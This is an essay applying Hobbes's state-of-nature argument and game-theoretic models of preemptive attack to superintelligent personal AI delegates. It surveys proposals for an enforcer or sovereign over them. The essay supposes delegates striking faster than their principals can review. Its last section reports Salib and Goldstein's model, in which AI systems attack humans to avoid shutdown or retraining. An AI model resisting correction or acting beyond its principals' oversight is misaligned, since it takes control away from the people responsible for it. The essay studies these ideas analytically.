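# Mutual fear, preemptive attack and the case for a sovereign over AI agents

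## Hobbes's argument and the society of personal AI delegates

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through his country's collapse into civil war and came to think that almost any government is better than none. In his best-known book, *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people without a government know they can all kill one another, so even those who would rather live quietly have reason to attack first. He concludes that only a power able to overawe them all can end the danger. Political theorists call the condition he described the state of nature, meaning that no power stands over the parties to protect them or enforce their agreements.

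Later writers applied the argument to states, which have no government above them. It may now also apply to the AI agents that developers are building to bargain and act for individual people. Suppose that every human has such an agent, and that these agents become far more capable than any human. Whether they would then be in the condition Hobbes described, and need the sovereign he prescribed, depends on what his argument assumes.

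### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes sets it out in the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. He wrote continuous prose, but the reasoning breaks fairly cleanly into steps:

1. People differ in strength and wit, yet the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.
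2. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want something that they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.
3. Anyone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land can therefore expect others to come with joined forces and take it, perhaps with his liberty or his life. The successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one. So people distrust each other.
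4. Given this distrust, no defence is as reasonable as anticipation: mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat.
5. Hence, as long as no common power keeps them all in awe, people live in a war of every one against every other.

Equality in the opening step means that people are equally vulnerable. In *De Cive*, his earlier book, first published in Latin in 1642, Hobbes argues that those who can do equal things to one another are equals, and that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do. Differences in strength or cleverness do not change this as long as everyone can be killed. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he gives a weaker, half-joking argument for equality of mind, that every man is content with his own share of wisdom and there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

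The step from distrust to attack also requires that each person be the sole judge of his own danger, a premise that chapter 13 mostly leaves implicit. *De Cive* derives it from everyone's right to preserve himself. A right to an end is useless without a right to the means, and somebody has to judge which means are necessary. If another man claimed to judge my danger, I, as his equal, could claim to judge his judgment, so each of us judges for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that almost anything might turn out to be necessary for survival, so this seemingly limited right becomes in practice a right to everything.

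Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people invade for gain. Diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them invade for safety because they fear that another party may attack. Glory makes them fight for reputation, even over a smile or a differing opinion.

Hobbes defines war as a period in which people know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary; all other time is peace. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This definition makes his conclusion easier to reach than it sounds, because a population may be at war even if nobody has fought for years. Much of the damage of war still occurs, because people do not farm, build or trade when they cannot count on keeping what they produce. Life in this condition is, in the book's most famous phrase, "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish,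 and short."

Hobbes cites his reader's own habits as evidence. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests inside his own house, even in a country with laws and officers. These habits are real, but they show that people take precautions against a minority of thieves, not that householders attack their neighbours.

That minority matters to Hobbes's argument because, without the greedy and the vain, chapter 13 does not explain what everyone is afraid of. His claim is therefore weaker than the one readers often attribute to him, that fear alone produces war. In the step about distrust, people fear an invader who has a motive of his own, which is to take the harvest. Hobbes then adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others, who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds", cannot hold out for long by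 defence alone, so they must expand too.

Hobbes's argument does not require many dangerous people. In the preface to *De Cive*, he answered readers who complained that he made all men wicked by nature. He replied that even if the righteous outnumbered the wicked, nobody can tell them apart, so even the most honest people are forced to suspect, anticipate and subdue others. If people could reliably identify the aggressors, the rest would have no reason on this account to fear one another. A security-seeker is a party that prefers peace to a successful attack and would strike only out of fear. Hobbes does not assert that war could break out among parties who are all security-seekers but are unsure whether the others are, so that claim needs a separate argument.

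### Preemptive and preventive attack

Hobbes's word "anticipation" covers two kinds of attack that later writers distinguish. In a preemptive attack, the attacker strikes because it expects the other side to strike soon, while a preventive attack targets a party that is not about to attack but might become dangerous later. Hobbes's description of the policy fits prevention much better, because the person who anticipates keeps mastering others until he sees no power great enough to endanger him, whether or not an attack is imminent or anyone even intends one.

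*De Cive* is more explicit. Hobbes argues there that someone who has a weaker party in his power does better to use that advantage to exact security for future obedience than to wait until the other is "full growne and strong" and try to regain control in a fight he might lose. His examples of the weaker party include a sick man and a child.

The difference matters for any cure, because visibly standing down may reassure a party that fears an imminent strike but does little for one that fears what the other side could become in ten years. Proof of peaceful intentions today doesn't establish what the other side's strength or intentions will be then. The preventive policy also has no natural stopping point among equals. *De Cive* concedes that victory cannot end the war, because the conqueror remains so exposed that it would be a miracle if even the strongest reached old age. Anticipation is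 therefore the most reasonable defence available but still a bad one, which is why Hobbes thinks people have such strong reason to get out of the condition altogether.

### Why agreements and alliances fail

An obvious way out is to agree on peace, and Hobbes says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, that reason recommends it. People should seek peace where they can hope for it, and each should give up his right to everything if the others give up theirs. The difficulty is who goes first. In a cash sale both sides hand over at once, so neither has to trust the other, but in a covenant at least one side performs later. Where both must perform later and no power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void, because the one who performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his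 enemy". A promise not to attack is always of this sort, since each side has to keep it every day. This difficulty is now called a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because neither can be sure the other will keep it.

Hobbes limits when suspicion can excuse a man from keeping an agreement. The suspicion must rest on a fact or sign that appeared after the agreement, because a fear that did not stop him from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Hobbes also holds that a ransom promised to a captor is binding. In chapter 14 he finds only two things that could hold people to their word: fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in keeping it. He thinks such pride is too rare to rely on, and that fear of the injured party works poorly without government because nobody knows who is stronger until they have fought. Much of the case against unenforced promises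 rests on these observations about human beings.

Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, examines substitutes for a common power. A small alliance gives no security, because a few extra fighters can then decide the victory, which encourages invasion. No fixed size is safe, since the alliance must be large enough, compared with the enemy it fears, that the enemy sees no clear advantage that would tempt him to attack. A large crowd does not help either if its members each follow their own judgment. They disagree about how to use their strength, obstruct one another, and fight among themselves when no outside enemy is present. If they unite under one command for a single war, that unity ends with the war.

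Hobbes makes a concession in the middle of this argument. If we could suppose a great multitude keeping the rules of justice with no power over them, he says, we might as well suppose all mankind doing the same, and government would be unnecessary "because there would be peace without subjection." He considers the supposition absurd for people, but it is much less clear that it is absurd for machines.

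### Enforcer and sovereign

His own remedy is for everyone to give all their power to one man or one assembly, called the sovereign. Each person covenants with every other to surrender to the sovereign his right to govern himself, which gives the sovereign enough strength to frighten them all into peace.

This remedy goes further than the problem so far requires. An enforcer is any body that punishes attacks and broken agreements, whether or not it is itself bound by law. A sovereign is an enforcer that no party can resist and that answers to no higher power. A police force that answers to courts and an elected council is an enforcer but not a sovereign. In chapter 14, Hobbes calls for a power with enough right and force to make people keep their agreements, and a limited enforcer might well have both.

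Hobbes needs a separate argument, about limits on authority, to get from there to a sovereign. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, if a government's authority is limited, someone must decide whether the government has overstepped the limits. If each subject decides for himself, the subjects will disagree and may fight over it. If a further authority decides and is itself limited, the same question arises about it, and so on without end. If it has no limits, it is the real sovereign. Dividing powers between several bodies is no better on this view, because the bodies may disagree and either paralyse the government or go to war.

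One can accept every step of chapter 13 and still reject this one. John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* came out about forty years later, preferred the state of nature to the arbitrary power of an absolute ruler. Hobbes's argument also has a well-known internal problem. He lets subjects resist when their lives are in danger, and he ends their duty to obey when protection ends. If each subject judges when that has happened, they are again relying on the private judgment that the sovereign was meant to replace.

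The distinction matters because a sovereign is hard to undo. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that subjects who have set up a monarch cannot lawfully transfer their obedience to anyone else without the monarch's permission. A sovereign can also arise by conquest rather than agreement. Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, distinguishes people who choose a ruler out of fear of one another from people who submit to a conqueror out of fear of him, and counts both as founding a commonwealth. A party that mastered everyone through anticipation would be a sovereign by conquest.

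Some designers of AI systems hope to enforce rules without a ruler. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, relies on smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out an agreement automatically and penalize any agent that breaks it. It calls the result "the sword without the sovereign". That is a fair description of the aim, but the proposal still listed its results as pending, and confiscating a deposit deters only attacks that are worth less to the attacker than the deposit.

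### A society of delegates

Personal AI agents already exist. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a shift from models that produce text and images to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, increasingly as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. He analyses them with the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies cases where one party acts on another's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on markets of AI agents, also defines agents as acting for human principals. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, looks forward to agents that represent people faithfully, negotiating and verifying on their behalf.

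In the limiting case, every human has one delegate, a superintelligent AI system that acts for that human, its principal, and is loyal to them. The delegates bargain, guard property, watch one another and, if necessary, fight. They do this faster than their principals can review, so a person may learn of a decision to strike only after the strike. No body has authority over all the delegates. This last condition is a stipulation, and it goes further than most of the proposals. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, for instance, imagines personal advocate agents working under a state that enforces their contracts.

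It is also an assumption that each delegate is loyal only to its user. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn that an agent may also reflect the aims of its developer, of the platform it runs on or of advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals". If one company had such influence over most of the delegates, there would already be a power above them, whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

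Some of Hobbes's premises carry over easily to AI delegates. Delegates would inherit their principals' conflicting wants, so if two people wanted the same house, their delegates would compete for it. Hobbes thought that bees and ants could live together without government because their private good and their common good coincide, which is not true of delegates built to serve one human each. Delegates could also fear one another in Hobbes's sense without feeling anything. He meant by fear "a certain foresight of future evil", which includes distrust and precaution as well as fright, and a machine that estimates the chance of an attack has that foresight.

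It is unclear whether Hobbes's other premises hold for AI delegates, partly because scholars still disagree about what drives the conflict in his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main explanations. People may be shortsighted and neglect their long-term interests, which one would not expect of a superintelligence. Passions such as pride and spite may overrule their judgment, and whether this applies to AI depends largely on whether a loyal delegate adopts its principal's vices. Or people may be fully rational but in a situation where each person's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone, and greater intelligence offers no obvious way out of that.

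Hobbes could also assume that every party has a body that anyone can kill, that nobody can see another's intentions, that striking early gives an advantage, and that words do not bind. These were reasonable assumptions about human beings. Which of them remain true when the parties are delegates?

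## How fear alone can lead to attack

Chapter 13 leaves open whether parties who all prefer peace could still attack each other out of fear. A simple game shows that they can. It also shows how much fear it takes to justify an attack, which depends on a few quantities that may be very different for AI delegates than for people.

### The strike game

Two parties choose at the same time whether to wait or strike, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives the results for one of them.

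| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | V | −L |
| It strikes | A | −C |

V is the value of peace, and A is the value of striking a party that waits. L is the loss from being struck while waiting, and C is the loss when both strike. A party is a security-seeker if V is greater than A, and an aggressor if A is greater than V. An aggressor would attack even if it felt perfectly safe. The first-strike advantage, L − C, is how much less a party loses by striking than by waiting when the other party strikes.

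Suppose a party thinks there is a chance q that the other will strike. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)V − qL, and striking is worth (1 − q)A − qC. Striking is better when

q(L − C) > (1 − q)(V − A).

The left side is what the party expects to save by not being caught waiting. The right side is what it expects to lose by attacking someone who would have left it alone. Solving for q, a security-seeker facing a first-strike advantage strikes when

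q > (V − A) / ((V − A) + (L − C)).

Take V = 10, A = 8, L = 100 and C = 60. A needless attack leaves this party 2 worse off, and being caught waiting leaves it 40 worse off than attacking would have, so the threshold is 2/42, or about 5 percent. The party would leave alone a neighbour it considered 97 percent safe and attack one it considered 94 percent safe, even though it would prefer that both of them waited.

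The threshold depends on the ratio between the two differences, so the severity of a war does not by itself make anyone quick to strike. If being struck means a loss of 100 and a mutual attack means a loss of 99, the first-strike advantage is 1 and the threshold rises to 67 percent. If L is below C, hitting first or hitting back only adds to the damage, so a security-seeker would do better to wait even if it were certain of being attacked. These claims are about what would be reasonable, and experimenters have used first-strike games in the laboratory to find out what people actually do.

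When V exceeds A and L exceeds C for both sides, they are playing an assurance game, in which each prefers to keep the peace if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. Economists often call this a stag hunt. Changing a single number can turn it into the better-known prisoner's dilemma. If A rises from 8 to 12, each party does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Fear then makes no difference, because even a party sure of the other's good intentions would attack. Reassurance can therefore prevent war in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

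The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that Hobbes thought most people would prefer peace if they were assured that others would keep it. Hobbes's war is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, they argue, though readers often describe it as one.

Fear can also keep the peace. If A exceeds V but L is below C, a party wants to attack only when it expects the other to give way. In this game, called chicken, a show of toughness that would cause panic in an assurance game may deter an attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, studied both patterns in a model where the aggressive move is a claim on disputed territory. They found that distrust causes conflict if the parties lose little by fighting and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, conflict comes from failed deterrence.

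A larger first-mover advantage makes it worse to be caught waiting, but it also makes it more tempting to exploit a peaceful neighbour. In the model, the first effect is larger because the parties are risk-averse, so losing a piece of territory hurts them more than gaining a piece of the same size helps.

### How fear spreads

The strike game takes the chance q as given, so it does not explain why a party would think its neighbour might strike. A party may fear a strike because its neighbour could be an aggressor, or because its neighbour could be afraid too.

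Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, analysed this second source in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calling it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his model, as *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes it, each side may attack by accident because of a false alarm. Each side knows this about the other and so becomes somewhat readier to attack, which gives the other a further reason to attack. An imperfect warning system is enough to start this process, even if neither side is greedy.

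In a numerical example, members of a large population meet in pairs and cannot tell what sort of party they face. The first-strike advantage, L − C, is 40 for everyone. The preference for peace over a successful attack, V − A, is spread evenly from −1 to 9. The tenth of the population with V − A below zero are aggressors, and the rest are security-seekers.

The aggressors will certainly strike, so every party has to put q at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, striking is better for any party whose V − A is below 40 × 0.1/0.9, or about 4.4. This is true of 54 percent of the population. Everyone can work this out, so q must be at least 54 percent. Striking is then better for any party whose V − A is below about 48. No party's V − A is higher than 9, so everyone strikes.

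This can happen without any attack, because the rounds are steps in each party's reasoning about the others. A clever party can go through all of them before anyone has acted. Parties that reason well are, if anything, more vulnerable than parties that stop after the first step.

The outcome is very different if the first-strike advantage is 2. The aggressors still strike, and they frighten the security-seekers who are closest to being aggressors into striking too, which brings the share who strike to 12 percent. The next round adds less than one percentage point, and the share settles near 13 percent. In this population, the share settles at around 30 percent if the first-strike advantage is just below a threshold of about 4.7, but everyone strikes if it is just above. Offensive weapons could therefore improve gradually for a long time with no visible effect, until one more small improvement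 leads everyone to strike.

A few aggressors can be enough to lead everyone to attack. If V − A instead runs from −0.1 to 9.9, only 1 percent of the population are aggressors. With the first-strike advantage back at 40, the share who strike still grows from 1 percent to 5, then 22, then 100. The process does require a range of parties from barely peaceful to very peaceful, without large gaps. If everyone except the aggressors had a V − A of at least 5, the aggressors would frighten nobody into striking. In general, fear leads everyone to attack if each security-seeker's threshold is lower than the share of parties more inclined to attack than it is.

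This supplies the argument that Hobbes did not give. In most of these meetings, neither party is an aggressor, and both would keep the peace if each knew what the other wanted. They fight because each must allow that the other might be an aggressor, or might fear that it is facing one. The argument requires only that the parties believe aggressors might exist, even if none is present.

The example has parties meeting two at a time, which sets aside the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection that when many parties are present, anyone who attacks one of them becomes a target for the rest.

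### The conditions in Baliga and Sjöström's models

If both parties know that they are in an assurance game, mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) doubts that such games explain much about war. He writes that the explanation is weak without a convincing theory of why the parties would end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them.

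Baliga and Sjöström's answer is that uncertainty can remove the peaceful equilibrium altogether. In their 2004 model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Arming costs a government c, which only it knows. Being unarmed against an armed rival costs d, which is larger than any possible c. Arming against an unarmed rival brings a small gain, μ, and a government whose c is below μ will arm whatever happens. Each government's c comes independently from the same distribution, and F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is c or lower. The two economists prove that both governments arm with certainty, however small μ is, if

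F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

They call this the multiplier condition. When μ is tiny, a government's threshold for arming is close to c/d, so the condition requires that the share of governments with lower costs always be at least as large as the threshold. An even spread of costs satisfies it. It fails if low-cost governments are rare enough, and then for small μ there is an equilibrium in which some governments stay unarmed.

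Their model of attack, in the 2024 survey, works similarly. Two parties each hold half of a divisible resource. A party that attacks alone wins everything with probability 0.5 + θ, and if both attack, each has an even chance. War costs each side φ, and attacking brings a further private cost c. War is certain under two conditions:

- The lowest possible c is below 0.5 + θ − φ − u(0.5), where u(0.5) is the value a party puts on keeping its half, and the highest possible c is above that figure but below θ. This means that some parties would attack without provocation, and none is so reluctant that it would wait if it were sure of being attacked.
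- The probability density of c stays below 1/(φ + u(0.5) − 0.5) everywhere. Costs must be spread out, because a large group bunched around the same high cost could keep the peace among themselves.

Suppose that parties value the resource in proportion to their share, so that u(0.5) is 0.5. Let θ be 0.4 and φ be 0.2, and let c vary evenly from 0.18 to 0.39. Both conditions hold, and everyone attacks even though just under a tenth of the parties are aggressors. But the first condition is demanding. Some parties must want to attack without provocation, so θ has to exceed the cost of war plus the lowest cost of attacking. In this example, θ is so large that a party that strikes alone wins nine times out of ten.

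These models also show some ways to stop fear from spreading. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the spread cannot start if both sides know even one side's preferences, because it depends on each doubting the other. Talk can also help, even when nothing obliges the speakers to tell the truth. In the equilibrium they construct for the arms race, the most peaceful governments send a conciliatory message, and so do the most aggressive ones, who hope to catch a rival unarmed. Governments in between send a threatening message, because they most want to know what the other side will do. When both sides send conciliatory messages, peaceful governments stay unarmed. Each knows that its rival is not one of the governments in between, and fear cannot spread without them. If governments that would always arm are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

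Baliga and Sjöström identify two cases in which talk does not help. One is Schelling's problem of false alarms, where each side already knows that the other means well. The other is a first-strike advantage so large that the parties are probably in a prisoner's dilemma.

A visible act can reassure more than words. In a version of the attack model that follows earlier work by Andrew Kydd, each party first decides whether to mobilise, and only those that have mobilised can attack. A party that stays unmobilised proves that it will not attack, but it risks meeting an aggressor. With the numbers used above, about 86 percent of parties would take that risk, and peace would hold in roughly four meetings out of five instead of never. Some security-seekers with low costs still mobilise, and when two of them meet, they fight because each takes the other's mobilisation as a sign that it may attack.

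### Learning from past encounters

All of this assumes that parties know how preferences vary across the population and can follow the reasoning to its end. In *War or peace?* (2006), Vanderschraaf criticises earlier attempts to deduce the outcome of anarchy from first principles for assuming that everyone ranks war, peace, exploiting others and being exploited in the same order. Following Hobbes, he distinguishes moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who most want to exploit others. He proposes a dynamical analysis of how the two types interact, which he thinks is a more promising way to predict the outcome.

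Suppose that each member of the population described earlier simply expects as many strikes as it saw in the last round. With a first-strike advantage of 2, if fewer than about 77 percent struck in the last round, the share who strike moves towards 13 percent. If more did, the share rises until everyone strikes. A population with a violent past could therefore stay at war while an identical one with a quiet past stayed mostly at peace. With an advantage of 40, everyone ends up striking regardless of how many struck at the start.

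Learning of this kind also requires that parties survive their mistakes. A party that waits and is destroyed learns nothing that it can use.

### When no peaceful division exists

In the argument so far, war depends on doubt about what others want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage can cause war without such doubt. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot punish his killer. Each gunslinger would shoot a man he knew to be harmless, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and are not security-seekers.

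Fearon shows when states could be in this position even though they could divide whatever they are disputing. If the disputed thing is worth 1 in total, a state that attacks first can expect its chance of winning minus its cost of war. A peaceful division will hold only if each side's share is worth at least that much to it. So no division can hold if the amounts the two sides expect from attacking first add up to more than 1. This happens when going first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the sum of the two sides' costs.

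Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each has a 0.7 chance of winning it by striking first but only 0.3 if the other strikes first, a first-strike advantage of 0.4. If war costs each side 0.15, an attacker can expect 0.55. Each side would then need at least 0.55 to prefer peace, which adds up to more than 1, so no peaceful division exists. If war costs each side 0.25, an attacker can expect only 0.45, and both sides will accept any division that gives each between 0.45 and 0.55. At that same cost but without a first-strike advantage, they would accept any division that gives each between 0.25 and 0.75. *Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, explains that first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the whole cost of war, but smaller ones still shrink the range of possible bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

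A peaceful division inside that range may still be too fragile to rely on, because fear can lead either side to attack. Suppose the two sides split evenly, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.25, and simultaneous attacks leave each with an even chance of winning. Peace is then worth 0.5 to each side, attacking first 0.45, a mutual attack 0.25 and being attacked 0.05. This is an assurance game with a threshold of 20 percent, so the bargain that Fearon's condition permits will still fail if either side thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to attack. If one side holds only 0.45, its threshold is zero, and the slightest suspicion is enough to make it attack.

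Powell argues that the parties can't simply agree to give up the advantage of striking first because preemption is a commitment problem. A state that keeps bargaining when it could have attacked weakens its own position by giving its rival the chance to strike first. The rival would have to promise not to strike, and the state can't rely on that promise if the rival would gain by breaking it. Powell measures a state's power by what it could secure for itself by fighting. In his general account, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would create.

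The same condition covers preventive attack, where the shift comes from a rival's growth. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the parties care enough about the future, Powell's formula implies that a state will attack now when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise permanently by more than 25 percentage points. The rival might sincerely want to promise restraint, but once it was strong enough it would have reason to ask for more. Hobbes linked the two kinds of attack by using one word for both, and the link has some basis, since in each case a party attacks now because it cannot trust what the other will do with a later advantage.

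### What an enforcer changes

An enforcer can interrupt this reasoning by penalising anyone who strikes a party that was waiting. If the expected penalty is 10, allowing for the chance that the enforcer fails to catch the attacker, then for the earlier party with V = 10 and A = 8, A falls to −2 and the threshold rises from about 5 percent to 23 percent.

The penalty also changes what parties believe about each other, and this effect can be larger. In the population where V − A runs from −1 to 9, an expected penalty of 2 is enough to turn every aggressor into a security-seeker. If everyone knows this, nobody is left to start the spread of fear. All can wait without having to trust each other's good nature, because they can see that nobody would gain from an unprovoked attack.

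A peace that relies on such a small penalty is fragile. With a first-strike advantage of 40, any rumour that led parties to expect more than about 3 percent of the population to strike would restart the process. An expected penalty of 20 would raise that threshold to about 36 percent. If the enforcer also punished those who struck in a mutual attack, an expected penalty above 40 would remove every reason to strike, although it would fall on frightened parties as well as aggressors.

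An enforcer can also make treaties binding. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an arms control treaty is only talk without an authority to enforce it. With such an authority, a mediator in their attack model can propose an equal division that takes effect when both sides sign. Both sides prefer this to the war that would follow a refusal, so both sign. But if one side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, it may gamble that the other is weak and demand too much. War then remains possible if the losses from fighting are small enough, even though the enforcer would have upheld any agreement.

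This arithmetic depends on the expected penalty and on whether everyone knows that the others face it too. It doesn't require a sovereign, because a limited body could supply both the penalty and that knowledge if it is strong enough to punish the parties it is supposed to restrain.

### The four conditions

For fear to lead security-seekers to attack, four conditions must hold together:

1. There is a first-strike advantage. It must also be large compared with what a party loses by attacking needlessly, or fear will stop at the parties who were almost aggressors to begin with.
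2. Parties doubt one another's intentions. A few possible aggressors, or a small risk of false alarms, may be enough, provided that other parties are close enough to the edge to be frightened by them.
3. No party can credibly bind itself to wait. A party that could make itself visibly unable to strike, or sign a treaty that it could not break, would give its neighbour much less to fear.
4. No third party imposes a sufficient penalty. The penalty must reduce the value of attacking by enough that parties expect each other to wait.

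Fearon's gunslingers fight even without the second condition, but only because each would gain by attacking a man who posed no threat, which makes it a war from temptation. For security-seekers, removing the doubt makes peace possible but not certain. If each is convinced that the other is about to strike, and going first is still an advantage, both will strike even though neither wants anything the other has.

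## The case for a sovereign over AI delegates

Few of the writers who want an authority over AI agents start from the mutual fear Hobbes described. Some think agents need a court to enforce their bargains, and others think people with weak agents need protection from those with strong ones. A few argue that AI systems would attack for their own safety, but they mostly discuss conflict between AI and humanity. The reasons matter because a court that only enforces bargains would have far less power than a sovereign.

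### Enforcing bargains

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants a much leaner state than today's. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining took little enough time and money. It usually takes too much, so governments impose general rules instead. Personal agents could make bargaining quick and inexpensive. In one of Krier's examples, a family's agent quotes diesel trucks a high price for using the street because the family's child has asthma. A truck's agent either pays or chooses another route.

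Krier still calls the state's role as enforcer "non-negotiable". If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to compel it. Someone who plans to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal. In his view, protecting citizens from violence is the state's first job, and agents could not bargain without that protection.

Bargaining also needs a starting point. Before neighbours can trade over noise, someone has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics, because the choice affects who ends up richer. Hobbes held that without a common power there is no property at all, only what each man can get and keep. Some of Krier's remedies for obstruction also need compulsion. If homeowners block a building by naming an absurd price, he would tax them on that price, and they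 would not pay the tax voluntarily.

On the question of whom an agent should obey, Krier proposes three layers, one inside another like Russian dolls:

- The outermost layer is the law, which the state enforces. An agent may not help its user commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a bioweapon.
- Within the law, the company that provides the agent sets its own rules and may refuse requests it considers harmful. Krier relies on competition to keep these rules tolerable, since a dissatisfied user can switch.
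- At the core is the user, whose preferences govern everything that the law and the provider leave open.

A delegate of this kind would be loyal to its principal only within the law, so it would refuse an order to rob a neighbour.

Krier argues for a state to deal with broken contracts and malicious people. He does not argue that peaceful agents would attack one another out of fear. He also assumes the state can overpower any agent. That is safe to assume of trucking companies, but a state could hardly compel superintelligent delegates without AI systems of its own that were at least as capable.

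### Unequal delegates

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues for something like a state on different grounds. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes gradual disempowerment as the danger that step-by-step improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover. Kulveit thinks that giving everyone a loyal AI representative, a natural remedy, would help a little but would not be enough.

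Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individuals hold 60 percent of the world's agency and that corporations and states hold 20 percent each. If individuals get AI representatives, corporations and states will presumably get them too, and can pay for more computing power. A citizen who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but the company is limited to the abilities of the best people it employs. That limit disappears once it can run a far more capable model than the citizen can afford. Even if companies could only run more copies of the models citizens use, they would still have an advantage, because a company's AIs can share information and work towards one goal, while citizens' AIs serve people who want different things. Kulveit's best guess is that people need institutions designed to preserve their power, "something like a state".

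This argument rests on inequality, and nobody in it attacks out of fear. A citizen's delegate could lose one negotiation after another without any violence. The argument also conflicts with Hobbes's starting assumption of equality, because parties that reliably lose to others are not equals in his sense. It supports a body that protects the weak, but that body need not frighten everybody into peace. Not every state could fill this role, since existing states are among the stronger parties that Kulveit worries about.

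Krier is less worried about inequality. He thinks the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. He also expects agents to become so cheap that wealth hardly matters, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he wants governments to subsidise agents for the poor. The phone is a poor comparison because a negotiator's value, unlike a phone's, depends on who is on the other side. Researchers could measure how much of an advantage extra computing power gives in a negotiation. Kulveit writes that his group tried to study AI systems bargaining with one another but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

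### Attack as the dominant strategy

Violence is central for Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. One is a law professor and the other a philosopher, and their subject is a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. They treat each side as a single player that can attack the other or ignore it. The payoffs for either side are:

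| | The other ignores it | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the other | 3,000 | 0 |
| It attacks | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 that peace would have given. They acknowledge that an assurance game or a game of chicken might also fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve.

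Salib and Goldstein trace the incentive to attack to current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent, and if the system resisted, the authorities would help the company. The AI therefore expects humans to shut it down, and humans expect it to fight back. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature even though a government exists, because the law does not protect the AI.

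They describe each side as fearing the other, but in their matrix, as in any prisoner's dilemma, the fear doesn't change either side's best choice. Their account also shows that an enforcer's penalties deter only a party with something to lose, since threatening to punish an AI that already expects deletion adds nothing.

A simple right not to be shut down would not reliably help. Humans might still exploit an AI that has this right, and the AI might obey. For this to work, the AI must receive more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if an unopposed attack yields 5,000 to divide, but not if it yields only 3,999, although the game is a prisoner's dilemma in either case. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

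Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injury. Hobbes saw that whoever performs first in a sale risks being cheated, and courts reduce that risk by making cheats pay damages. Courts couldn't enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left in which to sue. But they could enforce a small contract, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. Each side would then have a reason to keep the other in existence, so that they could go on trading.

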